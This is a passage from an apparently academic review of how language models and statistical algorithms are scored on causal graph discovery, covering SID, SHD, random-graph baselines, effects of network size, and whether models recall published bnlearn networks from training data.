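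SID also misses some errors. A graph that contains every true edge has an SID of 0, no matter how many false edges it adds. Peters and Bühlmann argue that a large enough sample would show the false edges to have no effect, but they suggest also reporting the difference in the number of edges. SID can also score an empty graph too favorably. Because the graph shows no causes to adjust for, the method takes each effect directly from the correlation, which is correct unless a common cause or reversed path distorts it. The empty graph's SID on the Asia network is therefore only 29 out of 56.

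CausalBN-Bench also reports SID, but its figures are hard to interpret. With a names-only prompt, the average SID for Asia is 7.4, far better than the empty graph's 29, even though the same models' average SHD is 34, far worse than the empty graph's 8. Most of the SID averages are close to the number of variables in the network, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues scaled SID or calculated it differently. SID also applies only to graphs without loops, and yes/no answers about each direction can produce loops.

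### Comparing with random guesses

An empty graph is one simple baseline. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, recommends another, a random graph with as many edges as the predicted one. Petersen compares it to the untreated plot in a fertilizer trial. Comparing two fertilizers shows which works better, but only an untreated plot shows whether either works at all. Most studies of causal discovery compare algorithms only with each other.

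Random graphs can score well. One of Petersen's examples has five variables and eight of the ten possible edges. Random graphs with seven edges had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75 for the skeleton.

For skeletons, as for directed edges, the expected precision of random guessing is the share of pairs that have an edge. Petersen shows that the expected recall is the share of pairs that the guesser links. A random skeleton for Asia with ten links would have an expected precision of 0.29 and an expected recall of 0.36. Adding a link raises the expected recall without lowering the expected precision, so it always improves a random guesser's expected F1.

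If links are placed at random, the number of correct ones follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of winning tickets in a handful drawn from a box. This gives an exact test of whether a skeleton is better than chance. In a study of depression and heart disease among 3,145 Danish men, an algorithm and two experts each drew 30 links among 22 variables, and ten matched. Chance would produce only about four matches, and the probability of ten or more is 0.002. The agreement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the precision of 0.33 is well below the random graphs' 0.86.

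Directions complicate the mathematics because each arrow limits where others can go without creating a loop. Petersen therefore simulates random graphs, and used them to evaluate five algorithms on the laboratory measurements behind Sachs, with a 20-edge version of the reference graph. All five had a higher SHD than the empty graph, which had an SHD of 20. NOTEARS, which treats the search for a graph as a continuous optimization problem, had the lowest of the five, 22, but drew only 16 edges. PC drew 24 edges and had an SHD of 23, compared with an average of 31.5 for random graphs of the same size. Only one in a thousand of those random graphs did as well as PC, so its result was the furthest from chance of the five. PC had clearly learned something from the data, even though its SHD was higher than the empty graph's.

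Other papers have begun to use such controls. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each estimated graph with a random graph that has the same number of edges, and counts how often the random graph's SHD is equal or lower. *CausalArena* includes a simple method that puts the variables in random order and uses regression to choose the arrows.

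The same check would be easy to run on language models, since it needs only the predicted graph and the reference graph. CausalBN-Bench doesn't include it in its comparison with the algorithms, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 Turbo's 1,225 errors on Hailfinder were fewer than chance would produce.

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* proposes a related test that doesn't need a reference graph. The test counts how often a proposed graph conflicts with the data, then shuffles the variable names on the graph and counts again. If the original graph fits no better than the shuffled ones, there is little reason to trust it. Petersen notes that the test isn't readily suited to algorithms such as PC, which have already used the independences in the data to build the graph. It would be well suited to a language model that works only from variable names, because such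 a model has not used the data.

### Adjusting SHD for size

Larger networks have room for more errors, so some researchers normalise SHD. Kumar and colleagues divide it by the number of ordered pairs. The table gives their averages for three networks, with the empty graph's score added from the edge counts:

| Network | Variables | No edges | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
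| AsiaM | 7 | 0.190 | 0.141 | 0.281 |
| Hepar II | 70 | 0.025 | 0.191 | 0.265 |
| Munin1 | 186 | 0.008 | 0.269 | 0.326 |

Dividing the number of errors by the number of pairs makes results on large, sparse networks look much better than they are. The larger models score slightly better on Munin1 than the smaller models do on AsiaM, even though the larger models make more than 9,000 errors on Munin1, which has 273 edges, and the smaller models make about 12 on AsiaM, which has eight.

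Babakov and colleagues report errors per true edge, which are easier to judge because a graph with no edges scores exactly 1 on every network. GPT-4o's pairwise answers scored worse than that. Its single-prompt graphs scored better, but only barely when the test included graphs with up to 50 variables.

### Allowing "uncertain"

Ordinary scores give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, add a third answer. They ask a model how likely an edge is and, separately, how likely it is that there is no edge. If the answers conflict or neither is convincing, they record "uncertain". The scores then become

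adjusted precision = TP / (TP + FP + α · UN)

adjusted recall = TP / (TP + FN + β · UE)

where TP is the number of true edges the model found, FP the number of false edges it added and FN the number of true edges it rejected. UN is the number of "uncertain" answers where there is no edge, and UE the number where there is one. The weights α and β run from 0, which makes uncertainty free, to 1.

Suppose a model accepts six of Asia's eight true edges and answers "uncertain" for the other two. It also accepts four false edges and answers "uncertain" for ten more. Its adjusted F1 is 0.75 with both weights at 0, 0.55 at 0.5 and 0.43 at 1. Replacing every "uncertain" with "no" would give an ordinary F1 of 0.67. With the weights at 1, the model would score higher by answering "no" than "uncertain", which defeats the purpose of allowing "uncertain" as an answer.

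Weights of 0 have the opposite problem, because a model could get a perfect score by accepting only the edge it was surest of and answering "uncertain" to everything else. Any score of this kind needs to come with the number of questions the model declined to answer.

Patel and colleagues tested six models on Asia, and scores were highest with both weights at 0. Raising the weights to 1 lowered the score by about 0.29 for GPT-4o and by 0.44 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to 1.00, so they can't have relied on avoiding difficult questions. But Asia is small and well known, and the study doesn't show whether the same models would abstain when they should on a network like Hailfinder.

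The choice of weights is also confusing, because Patel and colleagues describe an α higher than β as favouring abstention in their table of settings but as favouring asserting edges in their text.

### Which score for which purpose?

For an expert who wants a first draft to correct by hand, recall and the number of false arrows are more useful than SHD. Recall shows how much the expert would have to add, and the number of false arrows shows how much they would have to delete. An expert might accept ten false arrows to find seven true edges in the Asia network, but not the thousand or more that GPT-4 Turbo drew on Hailfinder.

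Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is more suitable when nobody will check the graph and a false edge is as harmful as a missing one. It should always be reported beside the empty graph's score. For comparisons between networks, errors per true edge are clearer than errors per pair of nodes. Comparing the result with a random graph that has the same number of edges shows whether it is better than chance.

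A graph for planning interventions should be scored with SID or, better still, by directly checking the effects that matter. A health agency deciding whether to discourage smoking needs the correct effect of smoking on lung cancer, but a mistake about X-rays may not matter. If the agency only needs to know which variables affect which, directly or indirectly, Petersen recommends a score that also counts indirect causes. Under that score, a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness would not be an error.

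Allowing "uncertain" as an answer makes most sense when another source can settle the question. In the chest clinic network, for example, three links have no direction, and an analyst could ask an expert about any that the model marked "uncertain". Accuracy over all pairs is the least useful score for any of these purposes, because a model can raise it on a sparse network by finding fewer edges.

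## What changes as the network grows

The fourth premise in the case for varied tests was that scores on small networks overstate a model's ability. Scores do fall on larger networks, but a larger network changes several things at once, and some of these lower scores even when the model's judgement is no worse.

### Four effects of size

The number of possible causal graphs grows extremely fast. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The number for n variables, a(n), follows from the numbers for smaller graphs:

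a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) · C(n, k) · 2^(k(n−k)) · a(n−k), summed over k from 1 to n, with a(0) = 1

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k variables with no causes. Each of these may or may not have an arrow to each of the other n − k variables, which form a smaller graph of their own. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once. For three variables, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

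This growth is a problem for programs that search through graphs. Peng, Wu and colleagues note that CAMML, which samples graphs at random and scores them against the data, scales poorly for this reason. A language model that answers one question per pair never compares whole graphs, so the number of possible graphs matters less. But a perfect result becomes less likely, because the model has more questions to get right. If a model answers 95% of questions about direct causes correctly, and its errors are unrelated, its chance of getting every answer right is 36% for the 20 questions in Cancer, 6% for the 56 in Asia, and about three in a billion for the 380 in Child.

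Edges also make up a smaller share of the ordered pairs of variables. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, while the number of edges in a sparse causal graph grows roughly linearly, as *DODO* (2025) notes in a review of graph sizes.

| Network | Variables | Possible graphs | Ordered pairs | Edges | Pairs with an edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 29,281 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
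| Asia | 8 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 56 | 8 | 14% |
| Child | 20 | 2.3 × 10⁷² | 380 | 25 | 6.6% |
| Alarm | 37 | 3 × 10²³⁷ | 1,332 | 46 | 3.5% |
| Win95PTS | 76 | 2 × 10⁹⁵⁶ | 5,700 | 112 | 2.0% |

Prompts can get longer too, if they list every variable or include the graph so far. Patel and colleagues argue that crowded prompts make models overlook information, and that performance then fails suddenly instead of declining gradually. They tested only one network, Asia, so this is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't apply to every method. Kumar and colleagues' prompts describe two variables at a time, so they are hardly any longer for Munin1, which has 186 variables, than for AsiaM, which has seven.

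Finally, large networks often have obscure variable names, although size doesn't reliably predict this. Kumar and colleagues class all of Munin1's names as code-like and none of AsiaM's. But they also class all 20 names in their COVID network as code-like, and only 16% of the 70 in Hepar II. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "s2251", a variable name from Water, which has just 32 variables.

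### The arithmetic of rare edges

Suppose a model says yes to half of the true edges and to 28% of the ordered pairs that have no edge, whatever the size of the network. These rates are close to the overall averages that Kumar and colleagues found. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate, E the number of edges and N the number of ordered pairs, then

F1 = 2rE / (rE + f(N − E) + E)

The model has the same true-positive and false-positive rates on AsiaM and Munin1, but its F1 is much lower on Munin1, the larger network. AsiaM has 42 ordered pairs and eight edges. On average, the model finds four of those edges and adds 9.5 false ones, so its F1 is 8 / (4 + 9.5 + 8), or 0.37. Munin1 has 34,410 ordered pairs and 273 edges. The model finds about 137 of those edges and adds 9,558 false ones, so its F1 is 0.03.

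The effect on precision is easiest to see in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × E / (N − E)

A yes answer from this model multiplies the odds that a pair has an edge by 0.5 / 0.28, or about 1.8. In AsiaM the odds start at 1 to 4.25, so a yes is right 30% of the time. In Munin1 they start at 1 to 125, so a yes is right 1.4% of the time. To match its AsiaM precision on Munin1 without finding fewer edges, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 28% to just under 1%.

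The next table compares this imaginary model with the results Kumar and colleagues published in August 2026. The "fixed skill" column comes from the formula, with the same two error rates in every row.

| Network | Variables | Edges | F1, fixed skill | F1, smaller models | F1, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | 7 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| River status | 15 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
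| COVID vaccine | 20 | 26 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Coal gasifier | 39 | 39 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hepar II | 70 | 123 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Munin1 | 186 | 273 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A model with constant skill would therefore show much the same collapse in F1 as the real models. Other measures changed much less. Between AsiaM and Munin1, the smaller models' F1 fell by a factor of 15, while their recall fell from 0.71 to 0.47 and their normalised SHD rose only slightly.

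### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

The fixed-skill model is a rough fit because real models did not start from the same error rates. A fairer comparison applies each group's own error rates on AsiaM to Munin1. The false-positive rates can be estimated from the published recall and SHD if every error is treated as either a missing edge or an extra one.

For the smaller models, rarer edges alone would have lowered F1 from 0.48 to about 0.04, which accounts for nearly all of the fall to the observed 0.03. For the larger models, rarer edges alone would have lowered F1 from 0.68 to about 0.09, a factor of nearly 8, but it fell by a factor of 22. The remaining factor of about 3 reflects worse answers, since their recall dropped from 83% to 48% and their false-positive rate doubled from about 13% to 27%.

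It would be easy to blame this remainder on size, but the networks in between don't support that. The gap between recall and the false-positive rate measures how well a model separates edges from other pairs, and it does not depend on how rare edges are. A model that answered at random would have a gap of zero. For the larger models, the estimates are:

| Network | Variables | Recall | False-positive rate | Gap | Code-like names |
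|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | 7 | 83% | 13% | 70 points | 0% |
| River status | 15 | 60% | 28% | 32 points | 7% |
| COVID vaccine | 20 | 55% | 8% | 47 points | 100% |
| Coal gasifier | 39 | 51% | 22% | 29 points | 100% |
| Hepar II | 70 | 59% | 19% | 40 points | 16% |
| Munin1 | 186 | 48% | 27% | 21 points | 100% |

The models judged pairs better in Hepar II than in the river network, which is less than a quarter the size, but their F1 on Hepar II was only half as high. The smaller models show the same reversal, with a gap of 29 points on Hepar II and 24 on the river network.

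The obscurity of the subject matter fits the results somewhat better than network size does. The two networks with the smallest gaps, on coal gasifiers and electrical tests of muscles, are both technical and full of codes. The COVID network also uses codes, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its descriptions refer to widely known public-health concepts. They conclude that size, rare edges and the accessibility of the language all play a part. They do not claim to have separated these effects, and six networks are too few to do so. AsiaM's lead may also be inflated, because the network may have been in some of the models' training data.

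### When the model draws the whole graph

As a network grows, true edges usually make up a smaller share of the possible edges. If the false-positive rate stays the same, a larger share of the edges a model reports will therefore tend to be wrong. The rate could plausibly stay the same when the model answers each question without knowing how many others there are. When the model draws a whole graph, it can limit the number of arrows, so the rate may fall as the network grows.

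Zhang and colleagues' single-prompt results with o3 are an example. From Child (20 variables) to Hailfinder (56), the number of ordered pairs grows eightfold. The SHD grew only 3.6-fold, not much faster than the number of edges, which rose from 25 to 66. Errors per true edge rose from 0.86 to 1.16. These graphs were not good, but they did not have the large number of false arrows that pairwise questions produce.

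On Win95PTS, breadth-first search with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead failed mainly by missing true edges. Its recall was 0.20, whereas its F1 and SHD on Insurance imply a recall of at least 0.66 there. Claude drew about 83 arrows on Win95PTS, of which about 22 were correct, so it drew false arrows for only about 1% of the ordered pairs without an edge.

Edges are rarer in Win95PTS than in Insurance, which would have lowered Claude's F1 even if its error rates had stayed the same. Its F1 would then have been between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on how many of its Insurance errors were reversed arrows, but it was actually 0.23. Rarity explains part of the fall, but Claude also missed far more of the true edges.

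The results for GES, which works from data, show that the larger networks are not inherently much harder to recover. Peng, Wu and colleagues gave it 5,000 simulated records from each network:

| Network | Variables | F1, Claude with names | F1, GES with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Water | 32 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Alarm | 37 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Barley | 48 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
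| Win95PTS | 76 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

GES faces the same rare edges and the same number of possible graphs as Claude, yet its F1 does not fall steadily with size. Its worst result is on Water and its third-best is on the largest network. Claude's decline must come from something that affects a language model more. Variable names are one possibility, since GES does not use them. Another is breadth-first search, since an early omission can cause more edges to be missed in a larger network. The conversation also gets longer as the network grows, which could contribute. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

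### Is there a limit near 50 variables?

Zhou and colleagues claim that models reach a limit near 50 variables, but they tested only models from 2023 or earlier and only three networks above that size. Even so, if models could no longer do the task at that size, the results should show a clear drop in performance there.

With names-only prompts, they don't. Here are the average F1 scores for questions about causes on some of the networks, beside the score from answering yes to everything:

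| Network | Variables | Average F1 | F1 from always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Child | 20 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Water | 32 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Mildew | 35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Barley | 48 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Hepar II | 70 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Win95PTS | 76 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The models did about as well on Win95PTS (76 variables) as on Child (20), and better than on Mildew (35). Among the three networks with more than 50 variables, their average score rose with size. As networks grew, the score from always answering yes fell much faster than the models' scores, so the models' advantage over that baseline was bigger on the large networks than on the small ones.

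The best evidence for a limit comes from the comparison with statistical algorithms, in which GPT-4 Turbo's SHD rises from 174 on Barley to 1,225 on Hailfinder. Rare edges can't explain this increase, because the error rate per ordered pair also rises, from 8% to 40%.

GPT-4 Turbo's errors per ordered pair fell to 27% on Hepar II and 16% on Win95PTS, the next two networks, whereas a limit on size should have raised them further. The length of the prompt doesn't explain the pattern either, because it should have made Win95PTS the hardest. The 500 records that GPT-4 Turbo received contain 38,000 values for Win95PTS, compared with 28,000 for Hailfinder and 24,000 for Barley. A feature of the individual networks, such as their subject or naming, is a more likely cause.

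These networks also differ in density. Hailfinder has 1.2 edges per variable, while Barley and Hepar II have about 1.8. Three large networks are too few to determine which difference matters.

Later results also make a fixed limit hard to defend. On Hailfinder, o3's SHD with a single prompt was about one-sixteenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, although Zhang and colleagues scored reversed arrows more leniently. By contrast, most of the drop in Claude's F1 had occurred by 48 variables. The size at which performance becomes poor depends on the model, the method and the network, and these studies give no particular reason to set it at 50 variables.

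### A thousand variables

Systems trained on numerical data have handled much larger networks than this. In *CauScale*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that reads a table of measurements and outputs a probability for every possible edge. It is not a language model and does not use variable names. They trained it on simulated networks of 10 to 500 variables, with data that included simulated experiments on single variables, and tested it on networks of 1,000 variables and 2,000 edges.

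Only 0.2% of the ordered pairs in these networks have an edge, a quarter of the share in Munin1. When the variables were linearly related, CauScale took less than a second and had an SHD of 230, compared with 2,000 for an empty graph. It recovered most of the network despite the rare edges and the large number of possible graphs.

It did much worse on polynomial relationships, which were not in its training data. Its SHD on these was 3,985, nearly twice that of the empty graph. The kind of data therefore had a far larger effect than most language-model studies attribute to network size.

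Size still had some effect, since having less data lowered CauScale's precision much more on large networks. CauScale starts from a statistical summary of how the variables vary together. When Peng, Chen and colleagues calculated that summary from 10 records instead of 500, average precision (which combines precision at every level of recall) fell from 96% to 86% on networks of 10 variables, and from 65% to 33% on networks of 1,000.

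CauScale shows that a neural network can handle a causal network of more than 50 variables. Its tests used simulated data, and Peng, Chen and colleagues leave real observations to future work. The result does not rule out a limit for language models, because they usually have only the variables' names, while CauScale has numerical evidence about every pair.

### A controlled test of size

Researchers could isolate the effect of size by taking subnetworks of different sizes from a single large graph, which would keep the subject and naming style the same. Hepar II would be a reasonable choice if they replaced its few code-like names.

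Picking the variables at random would not work, because removing one, such as "either disease" in Asia, can turn an indirect cause into a direct one. The solution is to choose sets that contain all the causes of their members. In Asia, smoking, lung cancer and bronchitis form such a set. The variables left out then cause nothing in the set, so omitting them neither creates a new direct link nor hides a common cause.

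The test could work as follows:

1. Choose ten variables that form such a set, and ask about all 90 ordered pairs.
2. Add variables to make sets of 20, 40 and 70, each containing all the causes of its members, and ask about the same 90 pairs each time. The correct answers do not change.
3. Run every size twice, once with only the two variables in the prompt and once with the full list.
4. As a further check, lengthen the list for the ten-variable network with names from an unrelated subject.

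If accuracy on the 90 pairs fell only when the prompt included the full list, the cause would be either the prompt's length or distraction by the other variables. The unrelated names would help tell these apart, since they add length but few plausible causes. If accuracy stayed the same throughout while F1 for the whole network fell, the rarity of edges would explain the drop. The original ten variables would tend to be early causes, so the test would need several starting sets and preferably several large graphs.

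A study that holds density fixed as the network grows must choose between two measures. Fixing the number of edges per variable makes edges a smaller share of the pairs, while fixing their share of the pairs gives each variable more causes. *CausalArena* fixes the share. It generates networks of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 variables in ten families of graph, and the range of densities depends on the family, not the size. In its basic random family, the midpoint of that range is 15%. If that is a share of unordered pairs, it means about seven edges among 10 variables but over 700 among 100. Fixing edges per variable is closer to the published networks, and asking about the same 90 pairs at each size keeps the rarity of edges from affecting the comparison.

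*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* has the closest existing design for language models. It uses random graphs of 5, 10 or 15 variables, with two different numbers of edges at each size, and takes all the variable names from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims. This controls for naming and density much better than comparing Cancer with Win95PTS. But the graphs are separate networks instead of parts of one network, and 15 variables is well below the sizes in dispute.

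*CausalProfiler* (2025) would make larger versions easier to build. It generates synthetic causal models and lets researchers set the number of variables, the expected number of edges and the share of hidden variables separately. They can set the number of edges with a formula, such as half the number of variables, or supply their own graph. For a names-only test, they would also have to give the variables meaningful names and ensure that the arrows between them make sense.

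### Do small networks overstate ability?

Network size does matter for the quality of finished graphs. An F1 of 0.68 on seven variables is a poor guide to what the same model will produce for 186. For pairwise questions, most of the difference between small and large networks comes from the rarity of edges in large ones, and researchers can predict it from the error rates before running the larger test.

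Small networks also have too few pairs to measure the low error rates needed on a large network. Suppose two models find every true edge, but the first wrongly accepts 1% of the other pairs and the second only 0.1%. AsiaM has 34 ordered pairs without an edge, so the first model would produce a perfect graph 71% of the time and the second 97% of the time, and a single run could easily fail to tell them apart. On Munin1, the first would add about 341 false edges and the second about 34, giving precisions of 0.44 and 0.89. This is a stronger reason to include large networks than a supposed limit on models' ability, and it matters more as models improve.

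The premise has much weaker support as a claim about causal judgement. The larger models in Kumar and colleagues' study separated edges from other pairs best on the smallest network and worst on the largest, but they did better on a 70-variable network than on two smaller ones. Claude's falling recall is better evidence of a real decline, although the networks it was tested on also differed in subject and naming. Varying network size is worthwhile, but a benchmark that does so should report recall and the false-positive rate for each network alongside F1, so that readers can see whether the model's answers got worse or the edges became rarer.

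## Recalling a published network versus inferring one

The models that Kumar and colleagues tested did best on AsiaM, the smallest of the six networks. AsiaM is also a version of one of the field's best-known examples, which software manuals have reproduced for decades. The models may have scored high on it because small networks are easier, or because the answer was in their training data.

### Three sources of a right answer

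A model can get an edge right by recalling the published graph, by using background knowledge about the variables, or by inferring the edge from evidence in the prompt. For smoking → lung cancer in the Asia network, all three lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

Recall and inference sometimes give different answers where the published graph is unrealistic. The Asia network, for example, has no arrow from smoking to tuberculosis. A model that used medical knowledge might well add that arrow, while one that recalled the graph would leave it out. When Jiralerspong and colleagues ran breadth-first search on Asia with GPT-4, the model drew seven arrows, all in the published graph, so it left this one out. Recall would produce the same result, but a single missing arrow is weak evidence for it.

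A prompt that gives only the variable names contains no evidence about the system, so a right answer must come from recall of the published network or from general knowledge. Corr2Cause isolates inference by stating the independences between variables and replacing their names with letters. General knowledge is harder to isolate than recall or inference, because names that let a model use what it knows about smoking and cancer also let it recognise the Asia network.

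### Completing a network from part of it

In October 2025, Srivastava and colleagues used three completion tasks to test GPT-4's recall of six bnlearn networks. They gave the network's name and its source, bnlearn, in every prompt.

- **Variables.** GPT-4 saw some of the variables and had to list the others.
- **Edges.** GPT-4 saw all the variables and some of the edges, and had to list the remaining edges.
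- **Both.** GPT-4 saw some of the variables and the edges among them, and had to supply the rest of the network.

The share that GPT-4 saw was 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%. These are the F1 scores at 0%:

| Network | Variables | Variables, from the network's name | Edges, from the names of all variables | Edges, from the network's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
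| Asia | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Child | 20 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The zero for Asia in the last column is misleading. Given just two of Asia's eight variables, GPT-4 supplied the other six and every remaining edge. General knowledge of chest disease would not lead anyone to a variable that means "tuberculosis or lung cancer", so this is strong evidence of recall. GPT-4 also listed all 20 variables in Child and all 37 in Alarm when given only the network's name.

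It reproduced the edges of those two networks much less accurately. Its F1 of 0.44 on Child is close to the 0.46 GPT-4 got from breadth-first search, so naming the network gave no visible advantage. In one trial on Alarm, GPT-4 was given three-quarters of the edges and found none of the others, which a model that had memorised the graph could have listed.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that models have probably memorised the bnlearn benchmarks. The evidence is convincing for Asia but mixed for the larger networks, where GPT-4 sometimes recalled the variables but not the edges. For Cancer, a perfect score on the edges is weak evidence of memorisation when the prompt lists the variables, because most people could draw the four arrows among smoking, pollution, lung cancer and its symptoms without having seen the network.

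The individual scores are also erratic. At 0%, the first and third tasks both supply only the network's name, yet GPT-4's F1 for listing Asia's variables was 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. On Child, seeing a quarter of the variables lowered its score for listing the rest from 1.00 to 0.11.

### Four newer graphs

To rule out recall, Srivastava and colleagues took four graphs from research published after 2021 and gave them to a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in that year. The first describes the effects of COVID-19 on the lungs, and groups of 7 to 12 experts helped build it. The second describes the disease's complications throughout the body. The third links brain scans and patient characteristics in Alzheimer's disease, and includes an edge if at least two of five experts drew it. The fourth concerns bus delays in Sweden. Nobody knows its true graph, so the reference consists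 of edges that experts consider certain and edges they rule out.

GPT-4 did badly on the completion tasks, scoring 0.00 on every version of the edge task for all four graphs. These scores don't show that it had no information about the variables, because breadth-first search with the same model gave an F1 of 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph. GPT-4 may have declined to complete a dataset it did not recognise.

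The next table compares breadth-first search with the best of the classical methods, which used simulated data. GPT-4 received no data, so its score is the same in both settings.

| Graph | Variables | Edges | GPT-4, F1 | Best classical F1, linear data | Best classical F1, non-linear data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
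| Swedish buses | 11 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

All four scores are far below the 0.93 that GPT-4 got on Asia with the same method. Srivastava and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory, but the newer graphs are also harder. The Alzheimer's graph has 1.7 edges per variable, compared with one per variable in Asia, and the five experts disagreed substantially about its edges. A human expert would not reproduce the consensus perfectly either, and the study has no human score for comparison.

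Memory of a published network can't explain GPT-4's result on the lung graph, because GPT-4 could not have seen that graph in training. Its precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.45 correspond to nine correct arrows out of ten, whereas an arrow placed at random would have had an 18% chance of being right. GPT-4 must have used what it knew about infections and lungs. It did much worse on the bus graph, where about four of its 16 arrows were correct.

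The results on the largest graph provide little evidence about memory because every method failed on it. GPT-4 drew roughly 90 arrows, of which five or six were correct, compared with about three expected by chance. The classical methods did about as badly, with a best F1 of 0.07, even though their data were simulated from the reference graph. Srivastava and colleagues take the results as a reason to combine language models with data, since this combination raised F1 on the smaller graphs.

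### The small networks are also the famous ones

GPT-4 could complete the edges of Cancer, Earthquake and Asia but not those of Child, Insurance and Alarm. The last three networks are both larger and less familiar than the first three, so a lower F1 on them could come from either difference.

The newer graphs help to separate the effect of familiarity from that of size. With breadth-first search, GPT-4 averaged 0.49 on the three graphs with 11 variables, which are unfamiliar and only slightly larger than Asia. That is close to its 0.46 on Child, which has 20 variables, and far below its 0.93 on Asia, so the gap between Asia and Child may not be due to size alone. A complete comparison would also need a large network that models can recall thoroughly. Alarm comes closest, but GPT-4 recalled its variables much better than its edges.

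Subject matter also complicates the comparison. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery*, tested open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Asia, Child and Insurance. Compared with random guessing, the models did substantially better on Insurance than on Child, even though Insurance has seven more variables. Darvariu and colleagues point out that Insurance mostly needs common sense, while one edge in Child concerns the oxygen level in a sick baby's thigh muscle.

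A second check for familiarity comes from Kumar and colleagues, who used a method developed by Babakov and colleagues. They gave each of their 12 models the citation for a network and a description of its subject, and asked it to list the variables. Another model, Mixtral-8x7B, matched the list to the real one. Kumar and colleagues flagged a network as potentially familiar if the model found more than 85% of the variables and its list was within 15% of the correct length. They then asked for the edges.

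Only five of the 72 combinations of model and network met both conditions, and all five involved AsiaM. The models' F1 scores for recalling its edges ranged from 0.50 for Phi-4 to 0.94 for Llama-3.3-70B. Three of the five models listed eight variables, as in the original Asia network, instead of seven.

Four of the five larger models were on the flagged list, compared with one of the seven smaller ones. The larger models' advantage on AsiaM, their biggest on any of the six networks, may therefore partly reflect better memory.

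Leaving AsiaM out also weakens the evidence that models judge edges less well in larger networks. The gap between the larger models' recall and their false-positive rate does not shrink steadily as networks grow from 15 to 70 variables, and the results are clearly worse only for Munin1, which has 186.

Kumar and colleagues say that their check can neither prove memorisation nor rule out familiarity with the unflagged networks. The check is also much harder to trigger on a large network. A model had to name six of the seven variables in AsiaM, but at least 159 of the 186 in Munin1, where all the variables have code-like names. A model could therefore remember many of Munin1's edges without triggering the check.

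### How often the training text states a link

General knowledge also comes from training text, so a model should answer more accurately about causal links that the text mentions often. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, tested this with OLMo and BLOOM, two open models whose training text anyone can search. They counted phrases of the form "A causes B" in that text and asked the models about the same links.

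"Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. On average, correct statements were 12 times as common as incorrect ones. Feng and colleagues grouped causal links by how often they appeared, and the models generally did better on the groups with more mentions. For OLMo, the rank correlation between mentions and F1 was 0.83 on links from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, and 0.97 on links from CauseNet. These correlations are based on group averages, so the number of mentions would predict the answer about any one link less well than they suggest.

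Frequently mentioned links may also be easier for other reasons. To isolate the effect of repetition, Feng and colleagues tested 100 causal links between invented words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these links into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on these documents. Its accuracy rose with the number of mentions. In other versions, they kept 1,000 correct statements and added statements that reversed or denied the link. The more they added, the less often OLMo gave the right answer when asked repeatedly.

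Repetition alone is therefore enough to teach a model a causal link, since OLMo had no other information about a blaonge. But models can do more than repeat what they have read. Feng and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about 100 ConceptNet links in different circumstances, such as whether rain causes flooding in a city with good drainage. The answer was yes 87% of the time without context, 96% when the context made the link more plausible, and 35% when it made the link less plausible.

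### Does answering from names count as discovery?

The dispute is partly about the word "discovery". Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which give right causal answers only where their training text contained them. This would explain how a program that learns only to predict text can answer causal questions. Observational data can't settle such questions without further assumptions, but Zečević and colleagues describe a "loop hole" in this rule. A model that learns which sentences are common also learns the causal facts those sentences state.

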